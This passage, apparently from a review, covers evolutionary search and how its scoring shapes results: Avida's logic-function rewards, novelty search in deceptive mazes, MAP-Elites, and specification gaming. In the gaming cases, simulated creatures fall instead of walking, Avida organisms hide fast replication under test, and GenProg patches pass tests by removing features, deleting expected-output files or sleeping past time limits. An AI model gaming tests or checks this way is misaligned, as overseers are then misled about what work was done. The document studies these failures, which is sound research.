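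Losing one or two rewards may still have lowered the success rate, which was 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when every function earned a reward. If the missing rewards made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Ten populations per set are also too few to tell which functions helped most.

The experiment also tested only populations rewarded for at least six simpler functions or for none. It is therefore unclear whether rewarding two or three would have been enough, or whether the result with so few would have depended on which functions were rewarded.

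### Old functions inside the new one

Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent in one successful population back through every mutation, counting a step each time an offspring differed genetically from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. The table lists some of the earlier changes, with fitness relative to the parent's.

| Step | Change in functions | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Gained NAND | 2.01 |
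| 20 | Gained OR_N, lost NAND | 2.01 |
| 42 | Gained AND_N | 8.00 |
| 56 | Gained NOR, lost AND | 4.00 |
| 85 | Gained OR, lost OR_N | 1.98 |
| 110 | Lost NAND | 0.49 |
| 111 | Gained EQU, lost AND | 8.00 |

New functions often replaced old ones, but the old ones sometimes came back. For example, this line had regained both NAND and AND by step 100. It never performed XOR before EQU, although the hand-written program produces XOR one operation before EQU.

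The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. When the researchers replaced them one at a time with an instruction that did nothing, 35 of the replacements destroyed EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions that were already rewarded. These figures describe only one genome.

The size of the final reward mattered because the mutation at step 111 that produced EQU also removed AND. Gaining EQU multiplied speed by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4, which gives the eightfold gain in the table. If EQU had earned a factor of less than 4, the same mutation would have lowered fitness.

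This kind of trade-off was common. Across the 23 successful populations, 20 of the mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. Most of them broke at least one function that the parent could perform, and more than half slowed down copying. The simpler rewards had built up useful code, but they also meant that a mutation changing that code could reduce an organism's reward.

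In the traced population, a mutation at step 110 removed NAND and halved fitness. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, and one of their descendants gained EQU at the next step. To test whether the earlier mutation was a coincidence, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first organism with EQU, and EQU disappeared. In two of the other 22 populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it.

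In their commentary *Evolution*, Barton and Zuidema (2003) explain how such pairs of mutations can succeed. A mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction *s* survives for about 1/*s* generations, roughly two in this case, and the second mutation has to occur in that time. They add that this happens fairly often in Avida because its mutation rate is high, but would be unlikely in most real organisms.

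### The objection that the experimenters chose the ladder

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this. Darwin proposed that complex organs arise by modifying simpler structures that were already useful, and an experiment without useful simpler functions could not test that idea.

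Supporters of intelligent design, who argue that evolution cannot explain complex living structures, made the objection at length. In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, Ewert, Dembski and Marks call the simpler rewards "stair step active information", meaning that the experimenters had put knowledge about the solution into the search. They also found that Avida performs worse without these rewards.

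Winston Ewert returned to the subject in 2014. He accepted that evolutionary theory needs a series of useful steps, but asked whether realistic cases would provide one, and wrote that "Avida has simply assumed an answer to that question." *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), a hostile reply on the blog The Panda's Thumb, quotes this remark and argues that a test of a theory has to include the conditions the theory specifies, and that natural environments are full of gradients for selection to follow.

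The two sides agree that EQU is much harder to evolve without rewards for simpler functions, but they disagree about what this implies for evolution in nature. The experiment shows that EQU can evolve if simpler functions are useful, but it cannot show how often natural environments meet that condition. Barton and Zuidema, who had no part in the dispute, similarly argue that the crucial issue is which variants mutation can reach and how fit they are.

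The experimenters rewarded every one- and two-input logic function except ECHO, which only repeats its input, and tracked the hardest, EQU. They did not have to work out a route to EQU in advance and reward each stage of it. The 36 reduced sets of rewards show that the result did not depend on one well-chosen step.

But all nine functions use the same nand instruction, and the rewards rise with the number of nand operations required, so progress on one function was likely to help with another. Lenski and colleagues did not reward unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, so their experiment does not show how similar the rewarded tasks must be to the final one to help.

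### Smaller rewards and limited ones

Nelson and Sanford objected instead to the size of the rewards. Even the smallest reward doubled an organism's fitness, and they argued that such large benefits are extremely rare in nature. They gave all nine functions the same reward and varied its size. No function became established when the benefit was 7.5 per cent or less, and roughly half did when it was about 20 per cent.

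Copying errors probably explain part of this. The AND function needs at least nine instructions in the right order, according to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*. Nelson and Sanford used an error rate of 0.75 per cent per instruction, so between 6 and 7 per cent of copies would have an error in one of those nine. A reward of 7.5 per cent would barely make up for the loss. Lenski and colleagues used an error rate a third as high, so smaller rewards might have worked in their experiment.

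Ofria tried limiting the rewards instead, so that the reward for each function shrank as more organisms used it, much like the resource sharing tried with cellular automata. Discover (2005) reports that EQU then evolved in every trial, in about a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected that the limits helped because several kinds of organism could coexist, each good at different functions. This account comes from a magazine article, which gives few details of the experiment.

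### Withdrawing and punishing old functions

Once EQU has evolved, the experimenter can stop rewarding the simpler functions. Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, took ten organisms that had evolved with all nine functions rewarded and used each to start ten new populations in which only EQU was rewarded. After 100,000 of Avida's time units, the length of the original experiment, only 7 of the 100 populations had lost all the other functions. The functions that survived often shared many instructions with EQU, so most mutations that removed them would have damaged EQU too.

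Genomes can also keep traces of old functions that no longer work. In *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) evolved organisms in environments that changed in a repeating cycle. When the changes were harsh, genomes accumulated disabled code from earlier adaptations, and populations could switch functions readily. Populations that had experienced milder changes adapted better to entirely new environments.

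Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, went further and punished an old function by taking processing time away from organisms that performed it. They started from an organism that could perform EQU and AND, and rewarded organisms each time they performed EQU. Performing AND had no effect on speed in one set of 100 populations and was penalized in the other.

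AND disappeared from only 1 population in the first set and from 47 in the second. The populations that had been punished for AND also performed EQU more often, averaging 343 times per lifetime, compared with 261 in the other populations. They even had higher fitness when the researchers tested them without the penalty, in the environment where the other populations had evolved.

The mutations that removed AND suggest why. Ostrowski and colleagues examined 46 of them. All had raised fitness while AND was penalized, but 32 would have lowered it without the penalty. Populations that only stopped earning a reward for AND therefore tended to keep the function, which made some of the better EQU programs harder to reach. The starting organism could already perform EQU, so this result concerns how well a population can improve EQU and does not show that penalizing AND would help EQU evolve in the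 first place.

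## The deceptive maze: searching for new behaviour instead of progress

The experiments so far all scored candidates on some kind of progress, such as a voltage difference, a share of correct answers or a logic function. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried leaving progress out. They evolved simulated robots to find their way through mazes. In the harder of two mazes, robots selected for closeness to the goal nearly always got stuck in dead ends. A search that ignored the goal and selected robots for stopping somewhere new solved the same maze in 39 runs out of 40.

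### A score that leads into dead ends

A neural network controls each robot. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four show roughly which way the goal lies. The network's two outputs turn the robot and drive it forward. A robot solves the maze if it is within five units of the goal when its time runs out.

The conventional fitness function was

*f* = *b* − *d*

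where *d* is the robot's distance from the goal at the end of the test and *b* is a constant that keeps every score positive. This function defines success correctly, because a robot at the goal gets the highest score. It also provides an early signal, since even robots that get nowhere near the goal stop at different distances from it. Without misleading walls, the score would rise steadily along the route.

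Both mazes, however, have dead ends that run towards the goal. A robot at the end of one may score highly because only a wall separates it from the goal, even though every open route there is long. Its descendants would have to give up some of that score to take the right path, and selection removes those that do. This makes the score deceptive, meaning that improving it leads away from the best solutions. Lehman and Stanley compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls and loosens only when they push both fingers further in.

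*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports the same pattern in a later set of mazes. In its hard maze, selection by distance reached a score of about 260 very early and then stopped improving because of a dead end in the upper right corner. In its most deceptive maze, selection by distance found no solution in 100 runs.

### How novelty search scores a robot

Novelty search replaces the distance to the goal with a measure of how unusual a robot's behaviour is. For a robot *x*, the score is

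ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* robots that behaved most like *x*, and dist measures the difference between two behaviours. These neighbours can come from the current population or from an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they first appeared. In the maze experiments, *k* was 15 and dist was the squared distance between the places where two robots stopped.

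As an illustration, suppose one robot stops in a crowded dead end 20 units from the goal, and its 15 nearest neighbours are all 4 units away from it. Another stops in an unexplored corridor 150 units from the goal, and its 15 nearest neighbours are all 50 units away. The conventional score puts the first robot ahead by 130 points. Novelty search gives the first robot a score of 16 and the second 2,500.

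The procedure needs few changes to an ordinary evolutionary program:

1. Test each robot and record where it stops.
2. End the run if any robot has reached the goal.
3. Otherwise, calculate ρ for each robot from the population and the archive.
4. Add a robot to the archive if its ρ is above a threshold.
5. Choose parents with high ρ, produce offspring from them and return to the first step.

The goal therefore still defines success, but only to decide when the run ends. A corridor also stops earning credit once many robots have ended up there. The archive records places the population has left, so that the search does not cycle between them. The archive need not be large, since novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs when Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries.

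### Results in two mazes

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty and distance with random selection, which gave each robot an arbitrary score. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

| Parents selected by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Scoring by closeness to the goal helped in the medium maze, but the search took 56,334 tests on average to find a solution, compared with 18,274 when scoring by novelty. In the hard maze, scoring by closeness did no better than random scores. Whether the early signal helped therefore depended on the layout of the walls.

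All three methods used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections and nodes. NEAT protects variety by limiting competition between networks with different structures, but this did not stop the distance-based search from getting stuck. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen cite earlier studies in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* that suggest why: very different genotypes can produce similar behaviour. A population can therefore contain many kinds of network that all drive into the same dead end.

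Lehman and Stanley repeated the comparison with a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. A score based on distance can favour falling forward, as in the earlier example of a walking robot. Over 50 runs, the controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those selected by distance. The best controller from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best one selected by distance walked 6.8 metres.

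This second comparison is less controlled than the first, because the novelty measure used the robot's position at every second, whereas the distance score used only its start and finish. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding the extra positions to the distance score would have favoured a particular style of walking.

### Choosing which differences count

Novelty search has no target, but *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* points out that the experimenter must still choose a function that describes each candidate's behaviour, and that this choice requires prior knowledge of the task. Researchers call the resulting description a behaviour characterisation.

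In the maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by where it stopped, so two robots that stopped in the same corner after taking different routes counted as identical. This choice was well informed because the goal is also a place. A search that keeps spreading its stopping points through an enclosed maze is likely to reach the goal eventually. If they had described robots by average speed, the population could have become very diverse without leaving the first corridor.

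Lehman and Stanley tested several other descriptions in the hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times during each test, which gives 400 numbers per robot, did not significantly reduce performance. Dividing the maze into a grid and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical did not significantly reduce it either, unless the grid was very coarse. A four-by-four grid performed worst, needing about 117,000 tests on average, roughly three times as many as the original description.

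Describing each robot by its distance from the goal did more damage. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Places equally far from the goal have the same description, so a robot that stops in an unexplored corridor 60 units away doesn't count as new if earlier robots stopped in a dead end at that distance. Even so, rewarding unusual distances worked better than rewarding short ones.

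The outer walls of the maze mattered too. Lehman and Stanley removed two of them so that robots could drive into an unlimited empty area. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and distance-based search in 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Outside the walls, a robot can stop somewhere new just by changing direction slightly. Novelty search scores this as highly as learning to turn a difficult corner, though it is much easier to evolve.

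The length of a robot's description does not by itself predict whether novelty search will fail. Novelty search did poorly in the open maze with only two numbers describing each robot, while a description with 400 numbers caused no trouble inside the walls. It did poorly in the open maze because robots could easily differ in ways that had nothing to do with the task. Gomes and Christensen's group built this problem into a set of test mazes by varying how much of the space a robot could ignore on its way to the goal. That share was about 30 per cent in their version of the hard maze and 99.5 per cent in their open one.

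The deceptive maze is still a standard test. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses it as a benchmark and again describes each robot's behaviour by where it finishes. Much of the evidence for novelty search therefore comes from a task where it is fairly obvious how to describe behaviour well.

### The case against ambitious objectives

Lehman and Stanley concluded more broadly from these results that a search can reach a difficult goal only through intermediate stages, which they call stepping stones. These stages often do not resemble the goal, so a score that measures resemblance ranks them low and selection discards them. A more distant goal requires more stages, which are also harder to identify in advance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* therefore states as a general rule that the more ambitious the objective, the less information its score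 gives about how to reach it.

The same work supports this with examples from outside computing. Natural evolution has no final objective, and technology, mathematics and art have developed without a single fixed goal. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley add the case of Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. They ask whether setting an objective in advance has a hidden downside. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book for general readers, Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work for modest aims, such as a better golf swing, but criticise their use for ambitious ones.

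The historical examples are weaker evidence than the mazes because they are drawn from discoveries that people already value, which leaves out the undirected exploration that led nowhere. They also concern unplanned success in general, whereas an engineer usually wants a solution to a particular problem. Natural selection also imposes a requirement, since every lineage has to reproduce. Lehman and Stanley accept this last point, and say there is no evidence that natural evolution is explicitly a search for novelty.

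Cuccu and Gomez challenged the method in *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011). They argued that earlier studies had used problems with a limited number of possible behaviours. On a task with a much larger solution space, they found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. Lehman and Stanley had already found much the same in the open maze, and had warned readers not to conclude that novelty search was "better" than searching for an objective.

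### Combining novelty with an objective

Cuccu and Gomez also used novelty to maintain diversity in an ordinary fitness-based search, which improved its performance. Gomes and colleagues review several ways of making such a combination:

- A weighted sum adds a share of the novelty score to a share of the fitness score.
- A multi-objective method keeps the two scores separate and prefers candidates that no other candidate beats on both.
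- A minimal criterion rejects candidates that fail some basic requirement and selects the rest for novelty.
- A split population selects half of its members for novelty and half for fitness.

In the open maze, a minimal criterion could reject any robot that left the building, which would limit the search much as the missing walls would have. But a fixed criterion requires the experimenter to know what a useful early robot must do. If no early robot meets it, the criterion can't guide the search. One variant therefore raises the requirement as the population's fitness improves. In earlier comparisons cited by Gomes and colleagues, this variant performed about as well as a weighted sum.

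Combining novelty with fitness helps once the search is close to a solution, because pure novelty search doesn't reward greater accuracy unless the more accurate behaviour is also new. Lehman and Stanley report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) proposes keeping the objective and dropping the explicit reward for diversity. It divides the maze into regions and scores each robot's progress towards the goal separately in each region. These scores add up to the original total, but keeping them separate means that a robot that does unusually well in one region can stand out even if its total is poor.

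### Quality-diversity search

The main later development is quality-diversity search, which looks for a large collection of good solutions that differ from one another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it using a function *f*(*x*) that measures how good a candidate *x* is and a function *d*(*x*) that describes its features. For every possible combination of features *z*, the search tries to find the candidate with *d*(*x*) = *z* that has the highest *f*(*x*).

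The best-known method is MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as filling in a map. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into cells. The program tests some random candidates and keeps the best one in each cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random and tests a changed copy of its occupant. If the copy belongs in an empty cell, or scores higher than the occupant of its cell, it takes that cell. Otherwise the program discards it.

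When each cell of the map represents a stopping place in the maze, a robot in a dead end competes only with other robots that stop nearby, so it cannot replace a robot in a distant corridor by being closer to the goal. *Objectives Are All You Need* describes a second maze task that suits this approach, in which the map records where each robot stops and the score depends on the energy it uses. The program then looks for a low-energy way to reach every part of the maze, with no particular destination.

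Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on a neural network that had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right of an eight-pixel input. The map had 512 by 512 cells, with the network's connection cost on one axis and its modularity, or how far it divided into separate groups, on the other. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites outperformed an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and an earlier method that combined novelty with local competition.

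Some of that advantage was built into the comparison, since the measures included how much of the map each method filled. But MAP-Elites also found better individual networks than the algorithm that selected only for correct answers, which is a more informative result. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four networks in the map and found that the lineages often passed through distant regions. They suggest that searching every region at once may supply stepping stones that a search confined to one region would miss. The paper was a preliminary draft, and they planned to redo all the experiments.

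The method can also show an experimenter the effect of a feature without rewarding it. In earlier work on soft robots, Clune and others wanted evolution to use more of a stiff, bone-like material, but it rarely did. Rewarding its use might have produced robots with far too much of it. If the amount of bone is one axis of the map, MAP-Elites searches for the best robot at each level, and the experimenter can then compare them.

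Someone still has to specify the axes. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) says that expert users set them. *DEI* (2026), which evolves programs that fight one another inside a simulated memory, uses the share of memory a program touches as one axis and the product of its length and average lifespan as the other. Two programs with different tactics but the same two values compete for one cell, and the weaker is discarded. If most of a map's reachable cells cover behaviour that is irrelevant to the task, most of the search will start from those cells.

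### When every robot scores zero

The mazes gave misleading scores, but in many robotics tasks all candidates score the same at first. One remedy for this bootstrap problem is to teach the task in stages. Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997) used staged evolution for prey capture, starting with an easy version of the chase and making it gradually harder. Helman explains in a summary of their paper, also titled *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior*, that evolving such behaviour directly tends to produce mechanical strategies. The staged populations evolved more effective behaviour that worked in more situations.

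Staging depends on the experimenter choosing the right stages, their order, and when to move on. Lehman and Stanley object that the right choices may be impossible to know in advance for ambitious tasks. Lenski's digital organisms needed less planning because they could earn rewards for nine functions in any order.

*Overcoming the bootstrap problem in evolutionary robotics using behavioral diversity* (Mouret and Doncieux, 2009) instead proposes exploring different behaviours until some robot scores above the minimum. Alongside fitness, the method uses a second objective that rewards robots for behaving differently from the rest of the current population. While every robot has the same fitness, selection depends only on this difference in behaviour. Once one robot makes some progress on the task, fitness also affects selection.

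They tested this on a light-seeking robot and got results similar to those of a method that rewarded a series of subgoals. Gomes and colleagues report that in later comparisons, novelty search with an archive could reach higher fitness in fewer generations, although behavioural diversity still found good solutions. Neither method needs a list of intermediate tasks, but both need a measure of how different two behaviours are.

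## Creatures scored on height and programs scored on tests

When a score leads evolution to useless results, most experimenters keep the objective and fix the score. The new score can also have a flaw that evolution may exploit. This happened with simulated creatures that had to walk or jump, and with GenProg, a system that evolves fixes for software bugs. The evidence from the creatures is anecdotal, but there are figures for GenProg because other researchers later checked hundreds of its patches.

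### Sims's falling creatures

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Each genotype described the body and the small neural network that drove its joints. To evolve walking, he scored every creature by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the first populations evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, rather than legs or snake-like movements. Some of these bodies somersaulted to travel further.

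Falling is easier to find than walking because it depends only on the shape of the body. A rigid pole of height *h* that topples without slipping moves its centre sideways by *h*/2, so over ten seconds

average speed = (*h*/2) / 10 = *h*/20

By this illustrative calculation, a 2-metre pole scores 0.1 metres per second and a 3-metre pole scores 0.15. Any mutation that lengthens a block raises the score a little, even if the creature has no working muscles. A walker has to push against the ground, recover its position and push again, and it may not move forward for half of that cycle. To match the 2-metre pole, it would have to cover a metre before the test ended.

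A fall could earn credit because every creature began the test in the position its genotype specified, and a tall body standing upright has stored energy. Sims removed this energy before measuring by running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. After this change, selection for speed produced creatures that crawled, hopped, shuffled or moved like inchworms. For swimming, he similarly gave more weight to speed late in the test so that one push at the start would earn less.

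Creatures also used falling in another experiment, in which pairs competed for control of a cube. Some evolved to be very tall and fell onto the cube before their opponents could reach it. Sims then made taller creatures start further away.

Other creatures exploited flaws in the simulator. Its first method of calculating motion built up errors at high speeds, and some swimmers gained speed from these errors by rapidly twitching small body parts. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of similar "bloopers".

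### Krcah's two measures of a jump

Peter Krcah, of Charles University in Prague, used a different simulator to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible. His first score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a tall tower that stood still.

The score counted a creature's own height as part of its jump. If a 15 cm creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, a 7 cm jump scores 14.5 cm. A motionless tower 29 cm tall gets the same score, and each extra centimetre of height adds half a centimetre to it.

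For the second set of experiments, Krcah measured the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a tower that stood still would score almost nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling, not jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

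Sims had published a third measure, the height of the creature's lowest part at each moment. The table compares the three measures for a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm, a uniform 70 cm tower and a top-heavy 70 cm pole. The figures are illustrative.

| Score | Jumper | Standing tower | Somersaulting pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity | 14.5 cm | 35 cm | More than 35 cm |
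| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | 7 cm | 0 cm | Up to about 70 cm |
| Greatest height of whichever part is lowest at the time | 7 cm | 0 cm | The height of its kick |

The somersaulting creatures' shape suits the second score well. As the pole turns over, its heavy head loses more potential energy than its light foot gains, so gravity supplies most of the energy for the movement. Sims's settling period might have removed that energy by letting the pole collapse first. It would not have fixed Krcah's first score, because a tower with a wide enough base is still standing after it settles.

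Sims's measure deals with both the tower and the somersault, but it gives less help at the start of a run because a creature scores nothing unless every part of it leaves the ground at once, which few random bodies are likely to manage. It also could not have excluded the creatures that used the collision bug, since they did leave the simulated ground.

### How Lehman and colleagues chose their cases

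The accounts of Krcah's creatures and Sims's early failures come from the 2018 collection of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, selected a "greatest hits" from the replies, and made the contributors of the chosen stories co-authors. Most of the stories are therefore first-hand. Lehman and colleagues point out that research papers usually report only the final, successful experiment, so the published literature leaves out many failures like these. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how often such surprises occur.

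In several of the collection's stories, researchers also had to fix their experiments more than once. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

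Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

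William Punch and a group of physicists were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the team gave up.

### GenProg's score

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on GenProg, the automated repair system they created. A user gives it a C program and a set of tests. The program passes most of the tests but fails at least one because of a bug. GenProg produces variants by deleting, copying and rearranging the program's existing code, on the assumption that the pieces of a repair usually exist somewhere in the program already. A variant's fitness depends on the tests it passes, and the search succeeds when a variant passes all of them.

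The tests are a proxy objective for correct behaviour, and because they check a limited number of cases, some wrong programs can always pass. Le Goues and her co-authors say that relying on tests was controversial at first, but it let GenProg work on ordinary software that had no formal specification. Most repair research still relies on tests, as does much of the recent work with language models.

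The score gives very little guidance towards a repair. Suppose there are 100 tests and the bug makes one of them fail. The original program scores 99 and a finished repair scores 100. A variant that changes the right line in almost the right way still scores 99 or less. The score can therefore rank variants by how much they have broken, but not by how close they are to a fix. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that most of the bugs used to evaluate GenProg had only one failing test. They argue that the genetic search "can easily devolve into random search" in such cases. A rival system called RSRepair searches at random, and its creators reported that it found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

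When the score doesn't guide the search, what it finds depends more on which edits it tries most often. In a program with 1,000 statements, there are 1,000 ways to delete a statement and about a million ways to copy one to another position. If a search deletes and copies equally often, it tries any particular deletion about 1,000 times as often as any particular copy. As with the falling creatures, the unintended solution takes fewer steps, so if a deletion and a proper repair would both pass the tests, the search will probably find the deletion first and stop there.

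### Empty lists and missing files

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a conference talk by another of GenProg's creators, lists some repairs that weak tests allowed. One of the first programs the team tried was a small web server. A bug in its handling of POST requests, which send data to a server, let attackers take control of it. The five original tests checked things like fetching a page but not POST, so GenProg was able to get rid of the bug by removing POST altogether. After the team added a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.

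MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that the output numbers were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the evaluator compared each variant's output with a target output stored in a file. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although all of them were plainly broken. One variant had deleted the target files when it ran, and because the evaluator gave a perfect score when the files were missing, every variant tested afterwards got one.

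Selection had little to do with this last failure. The empty-list program scored well because of its own output, and its descendants could inherit the advantage. The variant that deleted the files gained no advantage over those tested after it, because it broke the evaluator they all shared. From then on, the score couldn't distinguish between them, just as it can't when every candidate in a first generation scores zero.

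GenProg also got around a limit on each variant's processor time, which the evaluator imposed to stop variants that ran forever. Some variants slept forever instead, which uses almost no processor time. Weimer advises anyone writing tests for automated repair to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass them.

### How many patches were correct

GenProg's creators had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in widely used programs. Qi and colleagues downloaded the patches, ran them on the original tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They did the same for RSRepair and for AE, a related system that tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice. A "plausible" patch is one that gives the correct output on every test input, whether or not it really fixes the bug. (Some of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to a program's behaviour.)

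| System | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches that only remove functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Most of the reported fixes failed because the test scripts did not check the output properly. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. For the programming language PHP, the developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's evaluator ran it on the patched version, so a patch could change how the script testing it behaved. The evaluator also read only part of the code that a program returns when it ends, so a crash could count as a pass. Of the 196 patches reported for PHP, only 29 were plausible.

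Better scripts would still have accepted the plausible patches, and nearly all of the ones GenProg produced were equivalent to deleting a piece of code or returning early from a function. Typically, only one test used the feature that contained the bug, so a patch could remove the feature and still pass every test. One libtiff patch removed a faulty security check and reopened a vulnerability that could let attackers run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary things such as decompressing files.

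Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that only removes functionality. It works through a fixed list of simple changes, without evolution. On the same 105 bugs, it found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for 3, at least as many as any of the other three systems. This is strong evidence that evolutionary search contributed little on these bugs.

They also fixed the scoring by correcting the test scripts and adding tests that exposed every plausible but wrong patch, then ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, for two of the bugs, and all 13 were wrong. After they added two more tests to rule these out, GenProg produced no patches.

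Either GenProg's edits could not produce a correct patch for those bugs, or its search was too inefficient to find one. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016) supports the first explanation. It reports that two later systems, SPR and Prophet, found correct patches for some of the same bugs, and that GenProg's edits cannot produce those patches. GenProg might still be able to produce other correct patches.

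### When removing code is acceptable

A patch that only removes code can be correct. The 2020 study *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* describes a bug in a PHP function that compares parts of two strings. According to the study, Kali's patch has the same effect as the developers' fix, which only deleted the faulty condition. The bug is also one of the two that GenProg fixed correctly.

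Le Goues and colleagues argue that comparing every patch with the developers' version is probably too strict. One GenProg patch for the directory server OpenLDAP removed a faulty loop, which limited request tags to values up to 127. The server defines only 30 tags, so users would see no difference. In another test, GenProg closed a security hole in PHP but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When the researchers replayed 12,000 recorded PHP requests, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero.

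This is reasonable if the alternative is leaving a server open to attack until a programmer can look at it. But 12,000 past requests are only a sample of what users might do, and the result concerns one function on one site. The libtiff patch shows the opposite risk, since ordinary users might not notice a missing security check either.

### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers call a patch that passes the tests but is still wrong "overfitted". *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* summarises an earlier study that divided these patches into those that introduce regressions, breaking something that used to work, and those that fix the bug incompletely. Automatically generated tests were effective in reducing regressions.

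It makes sense that regressions are easier to catch, because a program can generate new inputs, run the unpatched software on them and require the patched version to give the same answers. But for inputs that trigger the bug, the old answers are wrong, so somebody has to supply the correct ones. Weimer similarly said that researchers knew how to generate test inputs but still had to work out what the program should do with them.

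The stopping rule also affects which patch a search returns. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* describes a 2015 experiment with versions of GenProg and Kali for Java programs. Each run stopped at the first patch that passed the tests, and the paper acknowledges that a correct patch might have turned up later. Since correct and overfitted patches both get full marks, the search returns whichever it finds first. Prophet avoids some of this problem by learning from patches that people have written and trying the most similar candidates first. Qi and colleagues credit it with correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs, 12 more than GenProg.

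A wrong patch does less damage if a programmer reviews it. Le Goues and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that overfitted suggestions lower a programmer's chance of fixing a bug, but that correct suggestions raise it by more.

### Lexicase selection

A total score doesn't show which tests a candidate passed. A variant that fixes the bug but breaks seven other things ranks below one that does nothing, even though it may contain the only useful change in the population. Lexicase selection, a method from genetic programming, avoids this by never adding the results together. To choose one parent, it works as follows:

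1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the tests into a random order.
2. Take the first test and keep only the candidates with the best result on it.
3. Repeat with the next test, using only the candidates still in the pool.
4. Stop when one candidate is left. If the tests run out first, pick one of the remaining candidates at random.

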